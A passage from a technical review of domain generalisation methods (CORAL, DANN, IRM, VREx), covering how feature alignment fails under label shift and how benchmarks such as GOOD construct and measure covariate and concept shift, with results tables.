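*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) notes that the domain generalisation version of CORAL groups examples by their recorded environment. With m training environments, it compares every pair:

penalty = average over all pairs (i, j) of (1 / 4d²) · ‖C_i − C_j‖²

*Biologically Informed Representation Learning for Robust Cross-Center Generalization of MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry* (2026) uses this form with 64 features, so the factor 1/(4d²) is 1/16,384. According to *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), the DomainBed version drops that factor. The same λ can therefore impose a very strong penalty in one study and a negligible one in another.

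DANN's domain classifier has one output per training environment. With three equally common environments, perfectly aligned features would limit its accuracy to 33%.

### When alignment removes a nuisance feature

Alignment is most likely to help when a property varies between environments but is unrelated to the label. Scan brightness is an example if both hospitals have the same mix of patients. Removing it from the features reduces the alignment penalty without making the label classifier less accurate. This is pure covariate shift, so there is nothing for IRM to correct.

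Using brightness gives ERM no lasting benefit here, but nothing in ERM's training objective removes it from the features. The network may pick up chance correlations in a limited sample, or compute lesion features that work only at the brightness levels seen in training. This can greatly reduce accuracy, as with the seven-colour digits, where ERM lost almost 50 points on the new colour.

Even in this favourable case, the property has to vary between the training environments. If all the training hospitals use the same scanner, brightness is already aligned, so the penalty doesn't discourage the network from using it. A network that produces the same features for all five training colours can still respond differently to the seventh, because the loss doesn't depend on that colour.

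### Colour is already aligned in Coloured MNIST

In the original Coloured MNIST, both training environments have equal shares of red and green, so a feature that records only colour has the same distribution in each. The same is true of a feature that records only whether the digit is above 4.

The environments differ only in how often colour and shape occur together. If colour is +1 for red and −1 for green, and shape is +1 for the digits 5 to 9 and −1 for the others, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every environment. Their covariance is 0.3 in the environment with 20% of the colours swapped and 0.4 in the environment with 10% swapped. The two covariance matrices therefore differ by 0.1 in each of their two off-diagonal entries, and the CORAL loss is (0.01 + 0.01)/16 = 0.00125.

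DANN does no better. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 65% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second. The best domain classifier guesses the second environment when shape and colour agree and the first when they disagree. It is right 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 2. For comparison, *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies feature alignment to engineering simulations, reports distances from 0.2 to 2.0 between the source and target outputs.

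The table compares three feature sets, each with its best classifier. The label loss is the average cross-entropy over the two training environments.

| Features kept | CORAL loss | Domain classifier accuracy | Label loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.00125 | 52.5% | 0.35 | 10% |
| Colour only | 0 | 50% | 0.42 | 10% |
| Shape only | 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 75% |

With a small λ, the network keeps both features and follows colour whenever they disagree. With this coding, colour alone is best once λ exceeds about 55. Shape alone is never best, because it has the same CORAL loss as colour and a higher label loss. A stronger penalty can therefore make the network discard shape, the feature that would have worked at test time. Real networks can rescale their features, so 55 is only illustrative, but colour and shape have equal CORAL loss regardless of the scale.

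Unlabelled test images would not break the tie, since red and green are equally common in the test data too. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists spurious correlations in the source data as a common practical limit of alignment, even when target data is available. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) turns off feature alignment in its own method on Coloured MNIST, on the grounds that the dataset has little covariate shift.

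### Alignment forces errors under label shift

On Coloured MNIST, alignment mostly fails to help. Under label shift, it can do harm. Suppose 50% of patients have the disease in one hospital and 80% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them will predict the disease equally often in both. Call that share q. The error rate in each hospital is at least the gap between q and the true share, so:

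error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.8| ≥ 0.3

A classifier could be perfect in the first hospital and wrong for 30% of patients in the second, or wrong for 15% in each, but no choice of q brings the sum of the two error rates below 0.3. This holds even if a doctor could diagnose every patient correctly from the original scans.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for two classes, which also covers imperfect alignment:

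error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ · (D_Y − D_Φ)²

D_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two environments, and D_Φ is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Φ. Better alignment lowers D_Φ, which raises the minimum error. In the hospital example, D_Y is about 0.27, so perfect alignment gives a minimum of only 0.04. The direct calculation gives a much stronger result, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

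*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the bound that methods combining invariant features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". That is too strong when the difference is small. With disease rates of 50% and 55%, the forced errors sum to only 0.05, and a method could offset that by removing a harmful nuisance feature. A moderate λ also leaves the features partly unaligned. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes the same trade-off for training on several environments, where alignment raises the label loss if class frequencies differ between them.

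Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, and they saw similar curves on data they had deliberately unbalanced. But the collections also differ in other ways, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of label shift.

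### Aligned features can lose information or match the wrong examples

Alignment can fail even when both environments have the same class frequencies. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single input x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The label is 1 when x is between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, so one simple rule classifies every input correctly in both environments. If a network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the features with label 1 are in the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses these features and is right about a value in one environment is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 1.

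Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace such failures partly to lost information. Even under covariate shift, P(Y|Φ) can change if the features discard part of X. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 50% of older ones in every hospital. Because older patients make up 20% of one hospital's patients and 80% of another's, alignment pushes the network to remove age. Without age, the same features correspond to an 18% risk in the first hospital and a 42% risk in the second, so alignment has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

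The other part of their argument concerns overlap between the source and target. In one of their examples, each input is a point with two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. In the source, the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one predicts the label with zero error. In the target, they always have the same sign. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both environments, so using either one also gives zero alignment penalty. However, a classifier trained on the first coordinate has 100% error in the target, while one trained on the second has none. Because the source and target points do not overlap, a learner cannot tell from the source labels and the unlabelled target points which coordinate to use.

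Johansson and colleagues argue that identical distributions are an unnecessarily strict goal when the environments overlap. A model can learn the right labels as long as the source contains enough examples of everything in the target, even in different proportions. They tested this with MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digit classes removed as the target. Every target digit also appeared in the source, so ordinary training should have been enough, but DANN performed steadily worse as they removed more classes.

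Another of their tests is more favourable to alignment. The target was MNIST-M, which places the digits over patches of colour photographs and so hardly overlaps with the plain digits. Earlier studies had raised target accuracy from over 55% to over 80% by using unlabelled target images. DANN still helped when Johansson and colleagues removed a few classes, but as they removed more, it eventually did no better than training on the source alone. Alignment can therefore succeed even when the domains hardly overlap, but only if it happens to match the right digits, which the penalty does not ensure.

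### Aligning features within each class

Both methods can be modified to compare images only with other images of the same class. Class-conditional DANN, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include in DomainBed, makes P(Φ|Y) similar across environments instead of P(Φ). *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) extends CORAL in the same way.

This means the hospitals with disease rates of 50% and 80% no longer have to produce equally many positive predictions, because healthy patients need only resemble other healthy patients, and sick patients other sick patients. It also rules out the crossed match in Zhao and colleagues' example, provided labels are available in both environments. Training environments in domain generalisation have labels, but in domain adaptation the target labels are unknown and a method has to estimate them.

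Class-conditional alignment can also detect the unstable feature in Coloured MNIST. Among images with label 1, 80% are red in one training environment and 90% in the other, while 75% show digits from 5 to 9 in both. In the ±1 coding, the within-class variance of colour is 0.64 in the first environment and 0.36 in the second, which gives a colour-only feature a CORAL loss of about 0.02. A shape-only feature still has a CORAL loss of zero, so its total loss is lower than that of the colour-only feature once λ exceeds about 7.

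That success depends on how the dataset was built, as *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out. If the mix of digits changed between environments, class-conditional alignment could fail where IRM would not. Suppose the digits 0 to 4 made up 50% of one environment and 80% of the other, with 25% of the labels still flipped in both. Among images with label 1, the share of digits 5 to 9 would be 75% in the first environment and 43% in the second. The penalty would apply to shape as if it were unstable, even though each shape still indicates the same label with the same probability.

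Class-conditional alignment assumes that each class has the same feature distribution in every domain once the network removes the nuisance features. This assumption is more plausible when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, than when the features cause the label. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies this distinction to methods that hold P(Φ), P(Φ|Y) or, like IRM, P(Y|Φ) fixed, none of which is right for every causal structure.

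Even correctly matching each class's features across environments does not fully protect against label shift. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, derive a bound on the risk in a new environment with separate terms for changes in class frequencies and changes in the features of each class. For example, suppose a classifier misses 20% of sick patients and misdiagnoses 5% of healthy ones. Even if the features within each class stay the same, its error rate rises from 12.5% when half the patients are sick to 17% when 80% are.

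A class often contains several distinct groups, such as different breeds of dog, and *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) argues that this makes even class-conditional alignment hard for adversarial networks. Too strong a penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the weight of a class-conditional penalty from 0 to 10 on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. As the weight increased, the features became steadily more alike across environments, but accuracy on the unseen environment peaked at a moderate weight and then collapsed, because the strongest penalties also removed information about the class.

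Another option is to combine the two families, as Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) do in *Joint Covariate-Alignment and Concept-Alignment* by adding an IRM-type penalty to CORAL. They do so because they bound the risk in an unseen environment by the risk in a training environment plus two mismatches, one between the feature distributions and one between the best classifiers for those features. The added penalty gives the method a way to ignore colour in Coloured MNIST, but the method still has CORAL's problem with label shift.

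### Where the error arises in trained networks

These examples show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur in trained networks. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) divided the error of trained models into four parts. They held the features fixed and refitted the final classifier with labelled data that the method would not normally have.

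| Part of the error | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Training underfitting | Error on the training environments |
| Test inseparability | Extra error on the test environments, with a classifier refitted to them |
| Training–test misalignment | Extra test error when one refitted classifier has to serve training and test environments together |
| Classifier non-invariance | Extra test error of the classifier that the method actually learned |

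Suppose these four measurements give error rates of 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The parts are then 2, 8, 5 and 15 percentage points, so half of the final error comes from the classifier rather than the features. Galstyan and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could identify the environment from the features, first using only the training environments and then including the unseen ones.

One of their datasets was a harsher variant of Coloured MNIST. Each environment assigned its own random colour code to each of three digits, so colour identified the digit perfectly within an environment, but the code did not carry over to other environments. CORAL, DANN and even ERM produced features that matched across the training environments, but the unseen environments remained easy to distinguish. Error in the unseen environments was usually above 80%, worse than guessing at random among three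 digits. The digits in those environments were still separable by their features, so almost all of the error came from misalignment and the classifier.

The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment within each class. With the right penalty strength, it matched the features across all environments and reduced the error to 9%. This supports class-conditional alignment on a dataset where only the colours change, though a stronger penalty made the features collapse.

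The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, with equal class frequencies. The unseen hospital was about as hard to distinguish as the training hospitals, so alignment carried over, but it did not help much. For the better models, test inseparability was the largest part of the error, meaning the features had lost information needed to recognise tumours in the new hospital. The error did not correlate with how closely the features matched. In Johansson and colleagues' digit experiments, by contrast, a classifier refitted to the target labels worked almost as well on DANN's features as a network trained fully on the target, so the features had lost little information.

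Galstyan and colleagues then tried leaving the features unaligned. They froze the features of a network pretrained on general photographs and trained only the final classifier with ERM. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart from their features, but the test error was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for ERM trained from scratch. The frozen network also had a different architecture and had seen far more images, so the improvement may have little to do with alignment. The result does show that a model can generalise to a new hospital while its features still reveal which hospital each image came from.

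## How benchmarks construct and measure a shift

The hospitals in Camelyon17 differ in their patients, staining and imaging at once, so a method's score on that dataset does not show which kind of change the method can handle. Researchers have tried to separate the changes by building both covariate and concept shift from a single feature, resampling data with known attributes, and measuring the shifts in existing datasets.

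### Two shifts from one feature

For each dataset in the GOOD benchmark, Gui and colleagues choose one or two features that should have nothing to do with the label, such as the colour of a digit, the number of atoms in a molecule or the length of a sentence. For each feature, they make one version of the dataset with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift. Six of the eleven datasets have two features, so there are 51 versions in total.

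In the covariate version, each value of the feature defines a domain, and the data are a mixture of domains:

P(X,Y) = w₁ · P₁(X) · P(Y|X) + … + w_D · P_D(X) · P(Y|X)

P_i(X) is the distribution of inputs in domain i, and w_i is that domain's share of the data. P(Y|X) has no index because it is the same in every domain. For the seven-colour digits, each colour is a domain, and the training, validation and test sets give weight to different colours.

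In the concept version, the data are a mixture of "concepts", each with its own relation between the feature and the label:

P(X,Y) = w₁ · P₁(X) · P₁(Y|X) + … + w_C · P_C(X) · P_C(Y|X)

Here P_k(Y|X) depends on k. Gui and colleagues set it with a table of rates, one for each colour and digit pair. For example, a rate of 90% for red and 0 means that 90% of red digits are zeros.

| | Covariate split of the digits | Concept split of the digits |
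|---|---|---|
| Training | Five colours, unrelated to the digit | Ten colours, each strongly linked to one digit |
| Validation | A sixth colour | The same ten colours, weakly linked |
| Test | A seventh colour | The same ten colours, with no link |
| What defines an environment | One colour | One set of colour–digit rates |
| Training examples | 42,000 | 29,400 |

The two versions also differ in size, so a gap between a method's two scores may partly reflect the amount of training data. The size difference is larger in GOOD-CBAS, a small synthetic dataset with 420 training examples in its covariate version and 140 in its concept version. Comparing methods within one version avoids this problem.

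In the covariate split, the environments differ in colour, which CORAL and DANN can remove from the features. In the concept split, they differ in how strongly colour correlates with the digit. IRM and VREx are designed to detect this kind of difference, but it can be very small. In GOOD-Motif, for example, each graph joins a base, such as a wheel, to a motif, such as a house, and the motif alone determines the label. The base appears with its usual motif in 99%, 97% and 95% of graphs in the three training environments. A rule that uses only the base therefore has error rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, with a variance of about 0.0003, compared with 0.0025 for the colour rule in Coloured MNIST.

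Gui and colleagues keep the environments' correlation rates close together because mixing very different correlations would weaken the overall correlation in the training data, and so weaken the shift they want to test. A stronger shift therefore requires environments with more similar correlations.

Benchmark designers cannot recolour or rebuild real examples. To create a covariate shift, they sort molecules by size, for instance, and cut the sorted list into training, validation and test sets. To create a concept shift, they assign each example to a concept with a probability that depends on its feature and label. Any remaining examples go into the last concept. Setting separate probabilities for each of the 70 classes in the Cora citation network would be impractical, so they divide the labels into a high and a low group and set probabilities for those.

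### Resampling data with known attributes

Wiles and colleagues start from datasets that record several attributes of each image. They assume that a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs:

P(attributes, image) = P(attributes) · P(image | attributes)

A red heart looks the same whether red hearts are common or rare, so the second factor stays fixed. The researchers can then create a shift by choosing which images to include. One of their datasets, dSprites, contains simple coloured shapes. If the task is to recognise the shape, the three shifts look like this:

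| Shift | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, for example | Every combination equally common |
| Low-data drift | Only a handful of red shapes | Every combination equally common |
| Unseen data shift | No red shapes, but at least two other colours | Every combination equally common |

Requiring at least two other colours ensures that colour varies in the training data. Wiles and colleagues adjust the strength of a spurious correlation by keeping all the correlated images and varying how many uncorrelated ones they add.

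Wiles and colleagues describe spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift as the building blocks of more complex shifts. With one label and one other attribute, the joint distribution is P(label | attribute) · P(attribute). Spurious correlation changes the first factor, while low-data drift and unseen data shift change the second. Together they cover every possible change in how often each combination of label and attribute occurs, but these frequencies alone do not determine how hard a shift is. In the experiments, every method recognised colours perfectly on unseen shapes, but not every method recognised shapes perfectly in unseen colours.

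Jiang and Teney (2025), in *OOD-Chameleon*, control the strength of several shifts at once. They needed many datasets with known shifts to train a model that predicts which training method will suit a new dataset. Each dataset has two classes and one attribute with two values, and its test set contains all four combinations equally often. Here is a training set of eight images:

| | Red | Blue | Total |
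|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Square | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A degree of 0.5 means no shift. The degree of label shift is the share of circles, 4/8, so the classes in this dataset are balanced. The degree of covariate shift is the share of red images, 5/8, so there are more red images than blue. For spurious correlation, Jiang and Teney pair each class with one value of the attribute, here circles with red and squares with blue. The degree is the share of images that fit the pairing, 3/8, so there is a mild correlation between red and square.

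Building a dataset means choosing the three degrees and the total size, then solving for the four counts. The number of red circles is half the total size times (the sum of the degrees − 1), which for eight images and degrees that sum to 1.5 is ½ × 8 × (1.5 − 1) = 2. Some combinations of degrees are impossible because they would require a negative count. For example, if 90% of the images are circles and 90% fit the pairing, at least 80% must be red circles, so the colours cannot be balanced.

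The degrees are also not fully independent. Suppose 70% of the images are circles and 70% are red, and the spurious correlation pairs red with circles and blue with the other shape. If colour and shape were unrelated, 58% of the images would fit this pairing (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Setting the degree of spurious correlation to 0.5, which is supposed to mean no shift, would make 64% of red images circles but 83% of blue ones, so colour would predict shape. A value of 0.5 means no correlation only if the classes or the colours are balanced.

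Jiang and Teney acknowledge that their covariate shift changes only how common each attribute value is. Wiles and colleagues call this kind of shift low-data drift. A method that handles it may still fail on a colour that is absent from the training data.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Many popular datasets were not built around a known shift, so Ye and colleagues measure the shift afterwards. They write p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution and z for the features that do not cause the label:

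diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

In a version of Coloured MNIST with 10% of the colours swapped in training and 90% at test, z is colour. The training and test images have the same two colours, red and green, so the diversity shift is 0. Each colour makes up half of the images in both sets, and for each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

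Nobody has a complete list of the features in z for photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the example comes from the training or the test environment. To do this well, the network has to find features whose frequency or relation to the label differs between the environments. They extract eight features per image, estimate how densely each environment's data fills the feature space, and sample 10,000 points from that space. Points where one environment has almost no data count towards diversity shift, and points where both have enough data count towards correlation shift. They sample every class equally often, which removes label shift from the estimate.

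They checked the procedure on Coloured MNIST, with 10% of the colours swapped in training and a varying percentage swapped at test time. The table compares their estimates, averaged over five runs, with values calculated from the definition. The last column assumes the dataset's usual 25% label noise.

| Colours swapped at test | Estimated correlation shift | Calculated, colour only | Calculated, colour and shape |
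|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate correctly falls to zero as the test data approach the training data. But it is closer to the values for colour and shape together than to those for colour alone, even though the definition excludes shape because shape is a cause of the label. The network may have kept some information about shape. Ye and colleagues argue that causal features hardly affect the estimate because their relation to the label is stable. This is true of shape on its own, but when the features include both shape and colour, the label depends less on colour, so a change in how colour relates to the label has a smaller effect.

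In another check, they made every test digit almost entirely blue, a colour absent from training. The estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift 0. They also varied the amount of blue while keeping the red–green correlation reversed between training and test, and found that correlation shift fell as diversity shift rose. The correlation measure counts only feature values that appear in both environments, so a low correlation shift on a dataset with many new feature values does not show that the old correlations still hold.

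### How much the estimates depend on the features

Three of the datasets in Ye and colleagues' study have a spurious feature with known proportions, so the estimates can be checked. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Men make up about 4% of the blond people in one training environment and 8% in the other, but half in the test data. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles against four backgrounds. Animals appear in 30 of the 820 training photographs taken on snow, but in 90 of the 100 in the test data. The calculated values below come from applying the definition of correlation shift to the spurious feature alone and averaging over the training environments.

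| Dataset | Spurious feature | Calculated from the proportions | Estimated by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Gender | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Background | 0.86 | 0.24 |

NICO's shift is the largest by construction, but its estimated shift is the smallest. A likely reason is that the network used for the estimate had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many animals and vehicles. If the network's features reveal whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle, the background adds little information about the label, and the estimate barely reflects the change in how the background relates to the label.

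The measured shift also depends on the network and how long it is trained. On Coloured MNIST, a network with 16 hidden units gave an average correlation shift of 0.79, and one with 1,024 gave 0.66. This difference is nearly ten standard errors when calculated from the correlation estimates alone. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between architectures, with a p-value of 0.70 for this pair, but a t-test gives that value when it pools the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero. With another architecture, EfficientNet, the average correlation shift rose from 0.45 to 0.90 as they lengthened the training from 500 to 4,000 epochs.

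The broad division between datasets is more reliable than the exact values. Coloured MNIST had almost no diversity shift with any of these networks, while PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon17 is less certain, at 1.07 ± 0.80, which is above the theoretical maximum of 1. Ye and colleagues also warn that a larger shift is not necessarily harder to handle. They use the measures to predict which methods are likely to do well on a dataset, rather than how well any method will do.

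### A second pair of measures

Zhang, He and colleagues propose different measures for covariate shift and concept shift in *NICO++*. Their measure of covariate shift is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidate models, between how often the two models disagree in one environment and how often they disagree in the other. If the candidates include every possible function, this measure equals half the total absolute difference between the two input distributions. Unlike diversity shift, it therefore also counts changes in how common an input is when that input occurs in both environments.

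Concept shift is measured as how often the labelling rules of the training and test environments would disagree. This rate is calculated once on the training inputs and once on the test inputs, and both the smaller and the larger value are reported. Because the true rules are unknown, models trained on each environment are used in their place.

On PACS, this gives a concept shift between 0.43 and 0.54, whereas Ye and colleagues found a correlation shift of 0.00. The substitution probably explains much of the gap. A model trained on photographs may classify a sketch of a dog as a horse, and the measure counts that error as a difference between labelling rules, even though any person would label the sketch as a dog. The measure can therefore report concept shift when the model has only failed to generalise, which covariate shift alone can cause.

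Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. They prove that a model's test error is at least the larger concept-shift value minus both the covariate shift and the training error, so no method can succeed if the labelling rules differ too much. Their dataset fits this recommendation, with a covariate shift of 0.34 and a concept shift of 0.15 to 0.19. But the recommendation applies to benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise familiar objects in new settings. A benchmark that tests whether IRM can discard an unstable feature needs a feature whose relation to the label changes.

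### How pure the constructed shifts are

None of the three approaches isolates a shift completely. Gui and colleagues concede that their concept splits also change P(X). For example, if 90% of red digits are zeros in training and 10% are at test, with all ten colours and digits equally common, red zeros fall from 9% of all images to 1%, while red threes rise from about 0.1% to 1%.

By the strict definition, the concept split of the coloured digits is a covariate shift. Gui and colleagues assume that the stable features fully determine the label, and they do not flip any digit labels at random. A red 3 is therefore labelled 3 in every split, however many other red digits are zeros. P(Y | colour) changes, but P(Y | X) does not, because X is the whole image. The same is true of the noise-free version of Coloured MNIST that Ahuja and colleagues built. The original Coloured MNIST does have a concept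 shift, because its label noise keeps shape from fully determining the label.

On GOOD's digits, shape predicts the labels perfectly, so training with ERM on enough examples should favor learning shape. If IRM scores higher than ERM there, the advantage would more likely reflect faster learning from limited data than a solution that ERM would never reach.

The covariate splits depend on the assumption that the chosen feature is unrelated to the label. The designers can guarantee this when they colour digits at random, but not when they sort molecules by size, since size may affect how a molecule behaves. Gui and colleagues admit that features related to the label are hard to separate from unrelated ones in practice, but argue that some association would not affect the results because the shifts they create are so large.

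Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, doubt that separating covariate shift from concept shift is worthwhile. They object that purely covariate or purely concept shifts rarely occur in practice, and that GOOD can create them properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones. They instead sort a graph's nodes by a structural property, such as how central they are in the network, then train on one end of the range and test on the other. This works on any graph but does not try to separate the two shifts. For example, when they split graphs by distance from a central node, the class frequencies also changed, which adds label shift.

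The objection from Bazhenov and colleagues is strongest when predicting how a method will perform in use, where several shifts usually occur together. It matters less when explaining why one method beats another, because an artificial experiment can show this if its designers know exactly what they changed. The coloured digits are therefore useful for explaining such differences, despite the misleading name of their concept split. GOOD's real datasets are harder to interpret because they lack both the full control of an artificial dataset and the natural mixture of shifts that Bazhenov and colleagues want.

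### Credit for the wrong reason

A method can score well on an impure split without handling the shift that the split is meant to test. If 90% of the digits in GOOD's concept split had their usual colour in training, about 2,940 of the 29,400 training images would have an unusual one. Spread over 90 unusual pairings of colour and digit, that is about 33 images per pairing. At test, these pairings make up 90% of the data. A method could therefore raise its test accuracy by learning more from rare images, without using the differences between environments to identify colour as unstable. VREx's results are especially hard to interpret because its penalty can respond to both the changing frequencies and the changing correlation.

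Training ERM with extra weight on the rare pairings can help tell the explanations apart. If ERM then improves as much as VREx does, VREx's benefit probably came from rebalancing the data. Wiles and colleagues reweight their baseline networks this way, so their comparison is stricter than one against ordinary ERM.

An unintended shift in a benchmark can also make a method look worse at handling the intended shift than it is. Suppose large molecules are more often active against a virus than small ones. A split by size then contains label shift, and CORAL and DANN will make errors because they force the features of both groups to match. These errors would look like a weakness under covariate shift, even if both methods would handle a change in size alone well. Balancing the classes within each size group before training would show whether label shift caused the errors.

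The same caution applies to datasets grouped by their measured shifts. Ye and colleagues classify NICO as dominated by correlation shift, but they also estimate its diversity shift at 0.11, almost half its correlation shift of 0.24. A method could do well on NICO partly because it copes with unfamiliar-looking photographs, and its score would still count in the benchmark as evidence that it resists spurious correlations.

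## Results when one dataset is given both shifts

The GOOD benchmark applies both shifts to the same feature of the same data, so it directly tests whether IRM and VREx do better under concept shift, and CORAL and DANN under covariate shift. Gui and colleagues tested ten methods on its 11 datasets in 2022, with 3 to 10 runs per score. Of the 51 splits, 34 have a shift. Twenty of these are for graph-level tasks, such as predicting a property of a whole molecule, and 14 are for node-level tasks, such as finding the subject of each paper in a citation network.

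### Counting the best scores

GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, scored best on 8 of the 34 splits. VREx scored best on 7, DANN on 4, IRM on 3 and CORAL on 1. Gui and colleagues conclude that on graph-level tasks VREx is especially good under covariate shift and DANN under concept shift. The table sorts the best scores by task and shift.

| Method with the best score | Graph-level, covariate | Graph-level, concept | Node-level, covariate | Node-level, concept |
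|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VREx | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CORAL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DANN | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The five other methods | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Number of splits | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

VREx won half of the graph-level covariate splits, which fits Krueger and colleagues' aim of handling both covariate shift and concept shift. But some of these wins are tiny. VREx led ERM by 2.8 points on Motif graphs with a new base, but by only 0.1 points on one split of PCBA, a molecular dataset. The evidence for DANN is weaker because its two concept-shift wins both come from one dataset, ZINC, and it also won two covariate splits.

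### Scores on four datasets

GOOD's *Leaderboard* is a later set of results, from a wider hyperparameter search and ten runs per score. The table gives each method's mean, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. Both the leaderboard and the 2022 win counts use checkpoints chosen on shifted validation data.

| Split | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif-basis, covariate | 63.8 (10.4) | 59.9 (11.5) | 66.5 (4.0) | 66.2 (9.0) | 51.5 (7.3) |
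| Motif-basis, concept | 81.3 (0.7) | 80.4 (0.8) | 81.3 (0.8) | 81.5 (0.5) | 81.4 (0.6) |
| CMNIST, covariate | 27.8 (3.2) | 29.0 (2.1) | 27.7 (2.3) | 29.5 (3.2) | 28.8 (1.5) |
| CMNIST, concept | 42.9 (0.7) | 42.7 (0.7) | 43.2 (0.6) | 43.0 (0.6) | 42.8 (0.6) |
| HIV-size, covariate | 59.2 (2.3) | 59.9 (1.6) | 58.5 (2.3) | 59.4 (2.9) | 62.4 (2.7) |
| HIV-size, concept | 61.9 (2.3) | Underfitted | 61.2 (2.0) | 60.3 (2.5) | 65.2 (3.1) |
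| SST2-length, covariate | 80.5 (1.1) | 80.8 (1.2) | 80.2 (1.4) | 78.9 (1.2) | 80.5 (1.4) |
| SST2-length, concept | 72.9 (1.1) | 77.5 (2.4) | 72.9 (1.0) | 73.0 (0.5) | 74.1 (1.5) |

CMNIST is the set of coloured digits described earlier. In HIV-size, the task is to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating, and the number of atoms in the molecule shifts. In SST2, the task is to classify sentences as positive or negative, and sentence length shifts. The HIV scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. The other scores are accuracies in per cent.

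### Little gain on Motif and the coloured digits

In the covariate split of Motif, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, while the test graphs have a path. CORAL scored 2.4 points above ERM on this split, and DANN scored 12.3 points below it. Both methods could be expected to do well, because the base varies across the three training environments and is unrelated to the label. Both align features, so alignment alone is unlikely to explain DANN's result. Its adversarial training is a more likely cause, though GOOD has no experiment that isolates it. Matching features across the training bases also does not guarantee that they will match on a path.

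All five methods scored within 1.1 points of one another in the concept split, where the base predicts the motif in training but not at test, even though this split should favour IRM and VREx. One reason is that ERM had little room to improve. It reached 81% at test, compared with 92% when there was no shift, whereas a network that used only the base would be right about a third of the time. ERM had therefore learned to recognise the motif in most cases. The base is also almost equally reliable in all three training environments, so IRM and VREx have little difference between environments to exploit.

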